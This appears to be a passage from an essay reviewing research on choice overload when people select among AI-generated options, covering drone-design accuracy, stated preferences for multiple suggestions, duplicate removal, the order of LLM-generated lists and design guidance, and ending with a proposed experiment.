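*Choice overload* is the idea that too many options make people choose worse or give up choosing. The drone study comes closest to testing this with AI proposals. Its three tasks came with 2, 8 and 16 designs, and people picked the best one less often when there were more designs. The researchers conclude that large sets overwhelm people.

To show overload, a study would have to find that the chosen design gets worse as the list grows, or that more people refuse to choose. A drop in accuracy is not enough, because the best option is harder to pick from a longer list. Someone who guesses is right half the time with two options and one time in sixteen with sixteen. Even a careful judge will miss the best of sixteen more often than the better of two, but may still choose a better design. In the normal model, a person whose estimates have a correlation of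 0.5 with the true values gains 0.28 standard deviations from two options, 0.71 from eight and 0.88 from sixteen.

People often say they want several options. In *Choice Over Control* (2023), a study of writing with AI suggestions, 75 participants preferred to see several suggestions at once and 23 preferred to see one at a time. One participant thought a list could lead to a better suggestion "when I might just have settled for the first one". These stated preferences do not show how much of the list people read.

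When people read only part of a list, repetition reduces the number of different options they see. If the owner's twenty slogans are in random order, the first five contain an average of 1.95 of the four selling points. If a program first removes the repeats, the owner can read the four remaining slogans with less effort and see all four selling points.

The order of the list matters too. Dracheva and Phillips (2024), in *Different Trajectories through Option Space in Humans and LLMs*, note that people usually think of their best options first. They found that GPT-3 often returned to earlier groups of ideas as it listed options, while GPT-4 did so less than people do. The top of a GPT-4 list may therefore be fairly varied. They compared the options by meaning, not quality, so their results don't show whether the model's best options also come first.

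Design guidance assumes that attention is limited. *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends offering varied options but not too many, with the most likely one first and perhaps preselected. That saves effort, but an owner who accepts the preselected slogan without looking further has not chosen among the options. The guidance also suggests describing how similar options differ. *Design Principles for Generative AI Applications* (2024) explains that outputs can be hard to tell apart, and that image generators such as Midjourney show them in a grid without highlighting fine differences.

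This advice is reasonable, but it is not evidence of how often people overlook near-duplicates. None of these experiments had people identify which AI proposals repeated one another, or varied the number of kinds of proposal while keeping the total number fixed. A direct test could show people lists of ten slogans, with two, five or ten different selling points across the whole list, and record what they read, which slogan they pick and whether they ask for more.
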